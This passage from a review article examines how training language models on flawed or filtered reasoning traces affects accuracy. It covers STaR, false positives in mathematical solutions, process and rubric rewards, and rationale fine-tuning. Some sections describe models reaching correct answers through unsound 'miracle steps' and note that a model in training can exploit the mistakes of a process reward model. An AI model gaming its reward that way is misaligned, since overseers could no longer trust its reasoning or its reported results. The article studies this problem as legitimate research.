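| 75% completely flawed | 12% | 0.58 |
| 100% completely flawed | 8% | 0.59 |

Familiar text can make good content easier to learn, but this experiment is some of the clearest evidence that the content itself matters. The flawed traces were about as familiar as the good ones, yet accuracy fell steadily as their share grew. When Gemma 2B trained only on flawed traces, its accuracy ended below the 12% it scored before this training.

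Some traces that reached the right answer were also flawed, and one of the paper's examples shows how a wrong step can still give the right number. A student must choose four courses from English, Algebra, Geometry, History, Art and Latin, including English and at least one mathematics course. The teacher model correctly counted 3 programs with both mathematics courses. For programs with only one, it chose one of the three remaining courses instead of two, but there are 3 ways to do either. It therefore counted 3 programs with Algebra and 3 with Geometry, which brought the total to 9, the correct answer.

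If the list had one more non-mathematics course, the same method would give 12, but the correct answer would be 16. Cancelling errors can explain why a flawed trace ends in a correct answer, but not why learning from that trace would help on other problems.

### Unfiltered traces in Hint Tuning

In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit from wrong answers in a current reasoning model. Their method teaches a model to write less on easy problems. They give increasingly large parts of a reasoning trace to a simpler model that doesn't use long reasoning, find the smallest part that lets it solve the problem, and train the reasoning model to write only that much.

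The table shows their tests of different training data on AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, two mathematics competitions with 30 problems each.

| Training data | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| All 1,000 of the model's own traces | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| Only the 421 with correct answers | 43.3% | 33.3% |
| 1,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model | 43.3% | 26.7% |
| Own traces, random words as section tags | 56.6% | 43.3% |
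| Own traces, special tokens only | 26.7% | 43.3% |

Fan and colleagues offer weak evidence for their conclusion that the reasoning process can matter more than the outcome. The model trained on the unfiltered set solved two more problems on AIME and six more on HMMT than the model trained on the filtered set, but the unfiltered set was more than twice as large. Filtering by answer also removed many long traces on hard problems, so the two sets differed in more than correctness. Every trained model did worse on AIME than the original model.

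The model's own traces worked better than DeepSeek-R1's, which fits the familiar-text mechanism, though the same caution about 30-problem tests applies. Fan and colleagues also argue that the model needs a clear boundary between its reasoning and its answer, but that the wording of the tags is unimportant. Random words did work about as well as meaningful tags. Using only special tokens, with no words, lowered the AIME score but didn't change the HMMT score.

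Their earlier measurements are more informative about length. On 68% to 75% of problems, giving the simpler model more of the trace could turn a right answer into a wrong one. If traces helped mainly by adding tokens, a longer portion of the trace should usually have worked at least as well.

### Order and content in long traces

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, used a larger model to test the order and the content of long reasoning traces separately. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, and then on damaged versions of the data. The table gives the average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

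| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| All words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

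The paper gives 56.7% as the average before training, but its four separate scores average 54.2%.

The title claims that structure matters and content doesn't. The first claim has good support, since shuffling the steps in the training traces removed most of the benefit even though every step was still on topic. Length and a reflective style clearly weren't enough to preserve it. The model trained on shuffled steps wrote longer answers than the one trained on intact traces, and over 92% of its answers opened with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

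The second half of the claim is too strong, since accuracy collapsed when all the digits were random. The model may have tolerated 70% random digits for a simple statistical reason. At that level, the right digit still appears in its place about 37% of the time, counting lucky replacements, while each wrong digit appears about 7% of the time. A model that learned these frequencies exactly would still give the right digit the highest probability. Once every digit is random, all ten are equally likely, so the model can't learn the right one from the training text.

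Training on wrong-answer traces lowers performance by only about three points, which is consistent with the errors being local. A long trace can contain many useful steps before the one that makes the answer wrong.

Two differences may explain why steps from other problems did harm in the bottom row but not in the maze study. A swapped maze trace is still a complete and orderly search, whereas Li, Cao and colleagues combined steps from many problems, so a trace could jump from geometry to combinatorics or begin with "Case 2". Their model also already knew a lot of mathematics, so bad training could make it worse, while the maze models had no prior knowledge to lose.

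### Rationales paired with wrong answers

Training can also do harm when the rationales don't match their answers. In *Fine-Tuned Thoughts*, Lin, Patel and Constantinides (2025) trained three 8-billion-parameter models on about 6,000 multiple-choice questions about industrial machines, such as which sensor can detect a particular fault. Mistral Large, a bigger model, wrote the rationales, which the researchers paired with incorrect answers in one version of the data.

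| Student | Before training | Matching rationales | Answers only | Mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.1% | 51.1% | 45.9% | 37.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 26.4% | 44.0% | 51.8% | 22.7% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 24.1% | 38.1% | 33.0% | 14.3% |

The paper reports drops of 13.3% to 21.4% from the mismatch. These are percentage points, and Granite's scores work out to a larger drop of 23.8 points. All three students did worse after training than before.

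Lin and colleagues infer that students learn the consistency between reasoning and outcome as well as the reasoning itself. That may be true, but in their experiment the answers were wrong as well as inconsistent with the rationales. A student trained on wrong answers without rationales might have done just as badly. In the maze study, where the traces didn't match but the paths were correct, accuracy didn't suffer.

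A fairer test would pair both correct and incorrect answers with both matching and mismatched rationales. If consistency itself matters, a mismatched rationale should hurt performance even when the answer is correct. Rationales don't always seem useful on this task, since Ministral scored 7.8 points higher with answers alone.

### From small maze models to large language models

Mazes are useful as a test because a program can decide whether each trace is valid, which nobody can do as reliably for pages of ordinary language. But a model trained only on mazes, from random starting weights, may use traces differently from one already trained on much of the internet.

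Valmeekam and colleagues partly tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a pre-trained language model, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with traces written in English.

| Fine-tuning data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| Paths only | 99.7% | 98.5% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
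| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 98.2% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

The large benefit that the small models got from swapped, irrelevant traces disappeared here. Swapped traces were no better than paths alone on any maze type except Searchformer-style, where both scored below 1%. The paper describes these results as largely consistent with those of the small models. They are consistent in one respect, since swapped traces gave much higher accuracy than no fine-tuning, although paths alone did too.

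Correct traces, by contrast, beat swapped ones by almost 23 points on depth-first mazes and by 15 on the drunkard's walk. For this model, whether the trace was relevant mattered when the problems were unfamiliar. The swapped version probably learned to answer from the maze without relying on the trace. Valmeekam and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen mazes in pretraining and needed only to learn the answer format.

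*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning pre-trained Llama and Qwen models on question-answering data with either correct or incorrect traces, always followed by the correct answer. Models trained on the incorrect traces were more accurate. In a related study, student models trained on DeepSeek-R1's long traces were the most accurate, although people found those traces the hardest to interpret.

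Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a trace works like an addition to the prompt. With T as the task and A as the added text, the model learns to write an A for which:

P(correct answer | T + A) > P(correct answer | T)

This formula does not require that a person can follow A, so a valid proof and a meaningless string could both satisfy the inequality. It is incomplete as an explanation because it describes the benefit but not how the text produces it.

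The small models show that a network can reach high accuracy after text that has no logical connection to its answer, and that rewarding correct answers can increase this tendency. They are poor evidence of how often this happens in large models. The 32-billion-parameter model of Li, Cao and colleagues gained almost nothing from shuffled steps, and Qwen3-8B showed no clear benefit from swapped traces.

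### Which mechanisms the experiments support

| Result | Mechanisms it supports | Mechanisms it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid examples in prompts | Format, with the ability coming from pretraining | Format alone, since unrelated examples failed |
| Swapped traces, small maze models | Extra computation, or general knowledge about grids | The teacher's belief, local errors, cancelling errors |
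| Swapped traces, Qwen3-8B | Answering from the input | Extra computation |
| Wrong-answer traces on MATH, GSM8K and MBPP | Familiar text, local errors | The teacher's belief about the answer |
| Wrong-answer traces on Countdown | Local errors, if these traces have fewer useful steps | Familiar text or format alone |
| Completely flawed traces | Local errors | Familiar text or format alone |
| Damaged long traces, 32B model | Local errors, orderly structure | Length or reflective wording alone |
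| Mismatched rationales and answers | None clearly, because the answers were also wrong | None clearly |

For pre-trained models, the best-supported explanation is that errors are confined to part of the trace. This explains why traces with wrong answers can help, why completely flawed ones hurt, and why the damage depends on the task. Familiar text probably adds to the benefit, as the paraphrase test suggests.

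Extra computation could still explain the results for the small maze models, but the experiments on pre-trained models give this explanation little support. The idea that rationales convey the teacher's belief about the answer is most plausible for short explanations of a label, where a few words can reveal the answer. It is a poor explanation for long mathematical traces, because students improved after learning from traces that ended in the wrong answer.

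## Keeping only rationales that reach the right answer

Developers usually discard traces with wrong answers, though these can sometimes be useful training data. A program can check an answer with very little compute, while checking the reasoning takes an expert or another model. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) states the assumption behind this filter, that rationales leading to correct answers are better than those leading to wrong ones.

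### STaR step by step

STaR stands for Self-Taught Reasoner. It starts with a language model, a large set of questions with known answers, and a few worked examples with rationales (ten for commonsense questions). Each round has five steps:

1. The model reads the worked examples, then writes a rationale and an answer for every question.
2. A program keeps the rationales whose answers are correct.
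3. For each question the model got wrong, the prompt now gives the correct answer as a hint, and the model writes a new rationale. The program keeps it if it ends in that answer.
4. The developers fine-tune the original model on everything the program kept. They remove the hints, so the text reads as if the model had found the answers unaided.
5. The new model begins the next round. The loop stops when accuracy levels off.

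Zelikman and colleagues call step 3 "rationalization", using the word much as Hase and colleagues did. Without this step, the model learns nothing from questions it can't yet solve.

The loop approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With r as the rationale, the gradient of the expected reward for one question is:

E[ 1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(ŷ, r | x) ]

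The term 1(ŷ = y) is zero when the answer is wrong, so it removes rationales that lead to wrong answers. It gives every other rationale full weight, however bad the reasoning.

The experiments used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, so the scores are of historical interest:

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting with worked examples | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
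| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

STaR beat answer-only training on both CommonsenseQA and GSM8K while using fewer of the questions. Hints added 3.7 points on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, but very little on GSM8K, where they contributed only 0.5% of the training problems.

The paper's appendix lists flawed rationales that the filter accepts. In one question, a squirrel ran up to its home, and the model had to say what a small dog was likely to be barking up. The model wrote, "Squirrels are not small dogs. Therefore, the answer is tree". Another question was where Billy was waiting for his wife to arrive from France. In the rationale, people wait for flights at airports, but the conclusion is that he was at the train station, the recorded answer. This model was trained with hints, and Zelikman and colleagues think it had learned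 that the hint is always right.

The loop may still improve the reasoning somewhat. Twenty crowd workers ranked rationales for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training, and they were 30% more likely to prefer the rationales generated after training. The workers also preferred these to human-written rationales, but many of the human-written ones were poor. One sentence about rivers appeared more than 400 times in a version of the human dataset.

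Zelikman and colleagues warn that tasks where guessing often succeeds, such as yes-or-no decisions, "yield many poor rationales", and they call filtering these out an open problem. Similarly, when they made the model's sampling more random to collect more data, incorrect reasoning led to correct answers more often. In arithmetic, the written steps gradually became nonsense and the model stopped improving.

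### How much bad reasoning the filter removes

The warning about guessing can be made precise. Let s be the share of rationales that are sound, and suppose that sound ones always reach the correct answer. Let g be the rate at which unsound ones reach it. After filtering, the sound share is:

s / (s + (1 − s)g)

If 450 of 1,000 rationales for a three-label task are sound and the other 550 amount to guesses, about 183 of those guesses will be right. The filter then keeps about 633 rationales, of which 71% are sound. The 45% starting share is what Zhou and colleagues found for GPT-3's true-label explanations, and is used here only as an illustration.

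| Task | g | Sound share after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Any task, with the answer supplied | 1 | 45% |
| Two labels | 1/2 | 62% |
| Three labels | 1/3 | 71% |
| Five options | 1/5 | 80% |
| Open-ended answer | 0.02 | 98% |

The filter multiplies the odds that a rationale is sound by 1/g, which is 2 with two labels and 50 when g = 0.02.

The formula holds only if sound rationales always pass. A sound rationale can fail if the answer key is wrong, or if the program doesn't recognise a correct answer in an unexpected format, a weakness that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls brittleness. If sound rationales pass at rate h, the share of kept rationales that are sound becomes sh / (sh + (1 − s)g). With two labels and h = 0.8, this share falls from 62% to 57%. If h is lower than g, filtering makes the data worse.

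Unsound rationales also reach the right answer more often than random guesses. On CommonsenseQA, simple heuristics such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question are right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The problem is worse on SNLI, where the 2018 model that saw only the hypothesis got 66% of labels right. With g = 0.66, the filtered share is 55% instead of 71%.

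The values of s and g also vary between questions. On a very hard problem with s = 0.01 and g = 0.02, for example, only 34% of the rationales kept would be sound. Sampling many attempts per problem brings more of these problems into the training set. Suppose a model never reasons soundly on a problem but reaches the right answer in 2% of attempts. It has a 73% chance of being right at least once in 64 independent attempts, and every rationale kept for that problem would be unsound.

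Repeating the loop could help or hurt. If each new model reproduced the filtered mix exactly and g stayed at 1/2, the sound share would rise from 45% to 62%, 77% and then 87%. But the training data includes the unsound methods that were best at reaching correct answers. A model that learns those methods has a higher g, so the filter removes a smaller share of its unsound rationales.

### When the writer already has the answer

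In STaR's hint step, g is close to 1 because the prompt contains the answer and the model only has to end with it. The filter therefore removes almost nothing.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how good such rationales are. The researchers had GPT-4 write arguments about whether 648 short programs solved a programming problem. GPT-4 had missed the bug in every faulty program on its own, so they prompted it to say what was wrong. For the correct programs, they used GPT-4's own verdict where it was right and a similar prompt where it wasn't. An answer filter would have kept all 648 arguments because each supported the correct verdict, but programmers found problems in 323 of them, or about half. GPT-4 is a 2023 model and the researchers had partly chosen the programs to fool it, so 50% is probably too high for current models.

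In another part of the same work, Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 insert an error into correct solutions to university-level problems, mostly with open-ended answers. Only 4 of the 95 corrupted solutions still reached the correct answer, which would put g at the opposite extreme, about 0.04. But GPT-4's task was to produce a wrong answer. Errors that models make when the task is to answer correctly lead to a wrong answer much less often.

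### Measured false positives in mathematics

A false positive is a solution with a correct final answer and flawed reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for them in solutions by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-Math models with up to 72 billion parameters. The problems came from MATH, AIME and the olympiad problem set Omni-MATH.

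Annotators read the solutions step by step and looked for four kinds of error: jumps in reasoning, logical errors, calculation errors and conceptual errors. In one jump, Llama-3.1-70B listed steps such as deriving and simplifying a formula, carried out none of them, and gave the right answer, 245. In one calculation error, Qwen2.5-Math-7B calculated ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as about 3.318. The true value is about 3.847, but the problem needed only the whole-number part, which is 3 for both values.

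The annotators were allowed to ignore minor errors that didn't affect the answer. Under that rule they might have accepted the cube-root solution, so the count depends partly on their judgement.

False positives were more common on harder problems and persisted when the models made more attempts. On AIME, Llama-3.1-70B had a higher false-positive rate than the much smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mainly because it skipped steps and made more logical errors. The gap between automatic and human marking was widest for pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts reaches the right answer. The formula predicts this for problems beyond a model's ability.

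Wang and colleagues also tested whether models could find the false positives in a set of 453 solutions. Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-Math-72B and GPT-4o all did poorly compared with the human annotators.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended only on the final answer. They then collected four solutions to each of 170 problems, 680 in all. Gemini-2.5-Pro drafted a list of error types, and four annotators with advanced mathematical training checked the solutions and refined the list.

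| Type of false positive | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 34 | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Gets 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the question asks for numerator plus denominator, which is 29 for both |
| Overgeneralization | 21 | Tests a rule for n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares it true for every n |
| Miracle steps | 21 | Derives x = −827, then writes the correct x = 73 |
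| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case the question needs |
| Irrelevant errors | 15 | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for \|x\| |

Some of these types are much more serious than others. A student who forgets to check that x isn't zero has nearly solved the problem, while one who jumps from −827 to 73 hasn't.

Annotators later labelled correct-answer solutions from this model and from a second version trained with a different reward. The shares below combine both models.

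| Test | Correct answers checked | Flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 316 | 14% |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 41% |
| AMC 2023 | 236 | 45% |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 53% |

Annotators rejected 152 of the answer-trained model's 403 correct-answer solutions, or 38%. If those 403 came from 680 attempts, as the design suggests, then about 35% of the unsound attempts reached the right answer. The g of 0.02 in the earlier table is therefore much too optimistic for this model. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess would succeed about once in 1,000 tries, and a filter with g that low should leave almost no flawed solutions. Most of this model's unsound solutions are instead partly right or rely on a shortcut that works.

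Mang and colleagues suspect that miracle steps come partly from memory. They made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most probable answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for other false positives. This fits the idea that the model recalls an answer when its derivation fails, but they acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. With 64 candidates, some of the correct answers could also be good estimates rather than memories.

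Stronger models had the same problem less often. Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions on which every correct answer from their small model had been a false positive. On these questions, GPT-5 had false positives in 4 of its 29 correct answers, Gemini-2.5-Pro in 8 of 27, Claude Sonnet 4 in 11 of 26 and o4-mini in 12 of 25. The questions were unusually prone to false positives, and o4-mini often left out steps, which made its solutions hard to assess. In the 2026 physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, 16% of correct solutions by newer models had a flaw.

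### Does reinforcement learning on answers improve reasoning?

A simple argument suggests that training should favour sound reasoning even when the reward depends only on the final answer. Suppose a fraction s of rationales are sound and always reach the right answer, while unsound ones reach it at rate g. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is s + (1 − s)g, or 0.725 when s = 0.45 and g = 0.5. Under GRPO, a sound attempt then scores 0.275 above the mean and an unsound one scores, on average, 0.225 below it, before dividing by the standard deviation. Sound attempts have an advantage whenever g is below 1.

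*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues from theory and experiments that rewarding correct answers also encourages correct reasoning. It introduces CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K attempts has both a correct answer and correct reasoning. Checking answers alone can hide an improvement in reasoning, because with enough attempts a model can reach many correct answers through flawed reasoning even before this training.

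The paper compares models before and after training on five mathematics benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 checks each rationale several times. The paper reports results under three rules: at least one check must approve the rationale, a majority must, or all must. The theory covers only the training problems, and the paper says that the theory does not guarantee sound reasoning on other problems.

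*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It instead tests whether a verifier model can predict the answer from the question and the reasoning. If the verifier can't, the written steps don't establish the answer for another reader. The title's other criterion, causal importance, is whether the model's answer depends on the reasoning. A model could write a sound rationale and still fail this criterion if it would have given the same answer without writing one.

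The maze experiments by Valmeekam and colleagues support both sides, since reinforcement learning on answers kept one model's traces valid but made another's much less valid. The 38% false-positive rate in Mang and colleagues' study shows that answer-based training can leave a lot of flawed reasoning, but the study has no comparable rate from before training, so it can't show that training made the reasoning worse.

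Some of the disagreement may be about what to count. Suppose training raises s from 0.3 to 0.5 and g from 0.2 to 0.6:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts with sound reasoning | 30% | 50% |
| Attempts with a correct answer | 44% | 80% |
| Correct answers with flawed reasoning | 32% | 37.5% |

The model reasons soundly much more often, so a score like CoT-Pass@K would probably improve. But a correct answer from this model is now weaker evidence of sound reasoning, so filtering its output by answer produces a slightly worse dataset. The claims in both papers' titles could therefore be true of the same model.

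### Rewarding steps instead of answers

The obvious alternative is to judge the steps. An outcome reward gives one score to the whole attempt. A process reward scores each step, given the problem and the steps before it:

r(x, earlier steps, this step)

Recchia and colleagues trace the comparison to two earlier studies. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues suggested that process supervision might catch errors that outcome-based training misses. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in mathematical solutions. Their process-supervised system solved 78% of test problems from MATH, substantially more than an outcome-supervised one. The reward models in that experiment were used to choose among sampled solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

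Human step labels are expensive, so developers usually train a process reward model to predict them. *VeriGate* (2026) contrasts these models with outcome rewards, which are reliable if the answer check is, but don't show which steps were useful. Process reward models give much more feedback, but they can be biased, and a model in training can learn to exploit their mistakes. *VeriGate* tries to add step-level feedback to GRPO without losing the reliability of the answer check.

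These reward models work much worse outside mathematics. *LSR-BEN* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,595 model-written solutions to problems in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. Three annotators looked for the first wrong step in each solution, and all three agreed on 76% of them. The score in the table is the harmonic mean of a checker's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on flawed ones, where it has to identify the first wrong step exactly.

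| Checker | Mathematics (ProcessBench) | Science and logic, average | Deductive logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | 77.8 | 28.7 | 22.1 |
| VersaPRM | 51.5 | 34.1 | 11.3 |
| GPT-5.5, extended thinking | 80.1 | 58.9 | 43.0 |
| Gemini-3.8-flash, extended thinking | 84.4 | 64.4 | 50.1 |

The top three rows are process reward models, and the others are general language models that Sun and colleagues prompted to find errors. VersaPRM's training data went beyond mathematics, which helped on average but not in deduction. Deduction is the closest of these tasks to checking validity, and the best checker scored only about 50 on it. Stronger models have come out since.

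These scores understate how useful the checkers could be as filters. A filter only has to reject a flawed rationale, even if it flags the wrong step. Without extended thinking, Gemini-3.8-flash let the first error pass in 24% of flawed solutions, compared with 57% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. Gemini-3.8-flash also accepted about 87% of correct solutions, averaged over the nine areas.

Suppose an answer filter on a two-label task has already raised the share of sound rationales to 62%. By the formula, a checker with those rates, accepting 87% of sound rationales and 24% of unsound ones, would raise the share to about 85% but would also discard 13% of the sound ones. The real figure could be lower, because flawed rationales that reach the right answer may be harder to catch than the mix of flawed rationales in this benchmark.

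### Rubric rewards

Mang and colleagues tried to make checking easier by giving the checker a rubric for each training problem. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote these ten-point rubrics to target the six error types in the taxonomy. A rubric might award points for checking that a denominator isn't zero. Each rubric also had to be fair to any valid method. Gemini then scored sample solutions against the rubrics, and a 4-billion-parameter model learned to predict those scores.

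This rubric model detected false positives with an F1 score of 0.693, compared with 0.549 for Qwen3-4B given only a list of the error types and 0.381 for an existing process reward model. Of the solutions it gave full marks, 17.6% were still false positives.

Mang and colleagues then trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 problems, one with a reward for correct answers and the other with the rubric score. They tested both on AIME 2024 with 1,024 attempts per problem:

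| | Answer reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| At least one correct answer | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| At least one correct answer with reasoning that Gemini accepted | 26.7% | 62.6% |

The rubric-trained model did better on both measures. Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer and more detailed solutions.

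Several details make the improvement in reasoning less certain. The error counts leave out solutions that Gemini had given a perfect score, so they miss errors the rubrics couldn't detect. Gemini also wrote the rubrics, supplied the training scores and judged the final solutions. It accepted only 9 of the 304 solutions that human annotators rejected (3%), but even that rate can let flawed solutions through when a model makes 1,024 attempts. If the model reaches an answer by flawed reasoning in 2% of attempts and Gemini's mistakes are independent, there is a 46% chance that Gemini accepts at least one flawed solution.

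Gemini also erred by being too strict. Mang and colleagues' annotators accepted 93 of the 388 solutions it flagged (24%), although they write that it makes very few spurious accusations. These errors probably lower the verified scores of both models, since Gemini was about equally strict with each.

The effect is smaller in the human labels than in the headline figures. Annotators found flawed reasoning in 38% of correct answers from the answer-trained model (152 of 403) and 33% from the rubric-trained one (153 of 457), a difference that could be chance. The number of sound solutions changed more clearly, rising from 251 to 304. If both models made the same number of attempts, rubric training mainly produced more sound solutions and did much less to make a correct answer a reliable sign of sound reasoning.

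### Testing a rationale on follow-up questions

Rubrics need a stronger model to write them. Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak (2024), in *Self-Training Meets Consistency*, proposed a filter called CREST that uses only the model in training. It works on multiple-choice questions:

1. The model writes 16 rationales for each question and uses each one to choose an answer.
2. For each rationale, the model answers a follow-up question about every option, asking whether that option is correct.
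3. The filter keeps a rationale if it led to the right answer and to no more than t wrong answers on the follow-ups.
4. After fine-tuning on these rationales, the model trains on pairs of rationales and learns to prefer the one with the better results.

A vague rationale might lead the model to the right option once and then fail to help it rule out the others. CREST is designed to catch this. But a rationale that only states "the answer is C" could pass every follow-up, so the filter doesn't solve label leakage.

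The follow-up score can also be misleading. With five options, a rationale that consistently supports one wrong option still gets three follow-ups right, because it rejects the other three wrong options. About 60% of the wrong-answer rationales on CommonsenseQA got exactly three right.

Lee and colleagues found that accuracy on CommonsenseQA and ARC, a set of school science questions, was highest when the filter allowed two wrong follow-ups. Allowing none left less training data but still worked better than filtering by the original answer alone.

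The table shows accuracy for Llama 3 8B. ReClor consists of logical reasoning questions from graduate admissions tests.

| Training | ReClor | ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 58.6% | 78.0% | 76.2% |
| Many rationales per question, filtered by answer | 64.4% | 80.7% | 78.5% |
| CREST's filter only | 66.1% | 81.4% | 79.4% |
| CREST, filter and preferences | 69.5% | 81.9% | 81.4% |
| Correct labels only, no rationales | 77.4% | 80.8% | 80.2% |
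| Correct labels, then CREST's preferences | 79.3% | 81.2% | 81.2% |

The filter alone added 0.7 to 1.7 points over filtering by answer, and the preference step added more. GPT-4o also rated the CREST model's reasoning higher on 100 ReClor questions, with an average logical robustness score of 2.95, compared with 2.66 for the model trained on answer-filtered rationales.

On ReClor, however, training on the labels alone beat every self-training method, and beat full CREST by almost eight points. With Gemma 7B, labels alone beat the self-training methods on all three datasets. Rationales still helped as a supplement. When Lee and colleagues trained a model on labels and then added CREST's preference step, accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.9 points, giving the best results on ReClor for Llama and on all three datasets for Gemma.

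## When training on rationales helps, does nothing or harms

Label-only training, which did so well on ReClor, is the right baseline for judging rationales, because a model that improves after training on rationales and answers might have improved as much from the answers alone. The result also depends on whether the model reads the rationale as input, writes it before or after its answer, or sees it only in training.

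### The early record on human explanations

CoS-E and ECQA both explain the answers to commonsense questions, but ECQA's explanations are fuller. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022), crowd workers compared the two on 120 questions. They judged that 85.8% of ECQA's explanations gave useful background knowledge, against 30.0% of CoS-E's, and that 83.3% of ECQA's gave away the answer, against 43.3% of CoS-E's.

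Sun and colleagues fine-tuned T5, controlling for explanations that leaked the answer without adding knowledge. Including 5% of the human explanations in training raised performance by 47.22% on CoS-E and 57.14% on ECQA. T5-generated explanations were a weaker training signal.

Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, found that human explanations helped T5 when it read them and hurt when it had to write them:

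| Dataset | No explanations | T5 writes the explanation | T5 reads the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E v1.0 | 69.5% | 64.6% | 87.8% |
| ECQA | 57.2% | 51.3% | 98.9% |

Label leakage probably accounts for much of the ECQA gain. Sun and colleagues point out that every ECQA explanation starts with the correct option, so a model can find the answer by its position.

Reading explanations helped reliably only if the model had trained with them, as with the BERT classifiers in Kunz and colleagues' study. In Yao and colleagues' tests on e-SNLI, T5 trained without explanations scored 90.7% when given none at test time and 67.6% when given them, while a version trained with explanations scored 98.1% when given them. On the commonsense datasets, models trained with explanations did worse than the baseline when the explanations were missing at test time. More training data made little difference,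 which suggests that training mainly taught T5 how to use explanations, rather than new knowledge.

Their measure of an explanation's value, TREU, adds two changes in accuracy. With A as accuracy, it is:

TREU = (A_train and test − A_none) + (A_test only − A_none)

The subscripts show when the model gets explanations. For e-SNLI, the score is 7.4 − 23.1, or −15.7 points. The total is negative, but it includes a benefit of 7.4 points, and a developer who plans to train the model needs only that figure.

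### Large gains in arithmetic, losses elsewhere

*Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with and without rationales on 18 datasets. For each dataset, GPT-3.5 wrote rationales for 20,000 training examples, and the researchers kept only the rationales that reached the correct answer. They fine-tuned one copy of LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model, to write a rationale and then the answer, and another to give only the answer.

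Training on rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four arithmetic datasets, including 50.9 points on GSM8K. It also helped on ARC's science questions, but accuracy fell on 11 of the 18 datasets. On QQP, where the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, accuracy fell by 9.2 points. Tuning the learning rate and training time for each model reduced that drop to 4.7 points, so some of the harm came from the training settings.

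Rationales helped most on tasks that the label-only model found hard. With the sign corrected, Zhu and colleagues' fitted line is:

change in accuracy = 0.673 − 0.803 × label-only accuracy

The paper prints a plus sign, which would predict a gain of about 140 points on a task where the label-only model already scores 90%. With the minus sign, rationales help when label-only accuracy is below about 84%. Part of this relationship is built in, because calculating the change involves subtracting label-only accuracy, and a model that is nearly always right has little room to improve. The 84% threshold is specific to this model and these datasets.

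To find out why rationales hurt, Zhu and colleagues replaced them on three datasets with meaningless tokens, matching the average rationale's length approximately. Accuracy returned to roughly the label-only level, so the damage came from the content of the rationales rather than the extra tokens.

They also examined 100 questions that the label-only model got right and the rationale-trained model got wrong. The rationale was unreasonable in 57% of them, was off topic in 18% and only restated the question in 23%. In one unreasonable case, the model had to decide who "wakes up late", given that this is why Jeffrey stays up later than Hunter. It wrote that "the other person" wakes up late and chose Hunter instead of Jeffrey.

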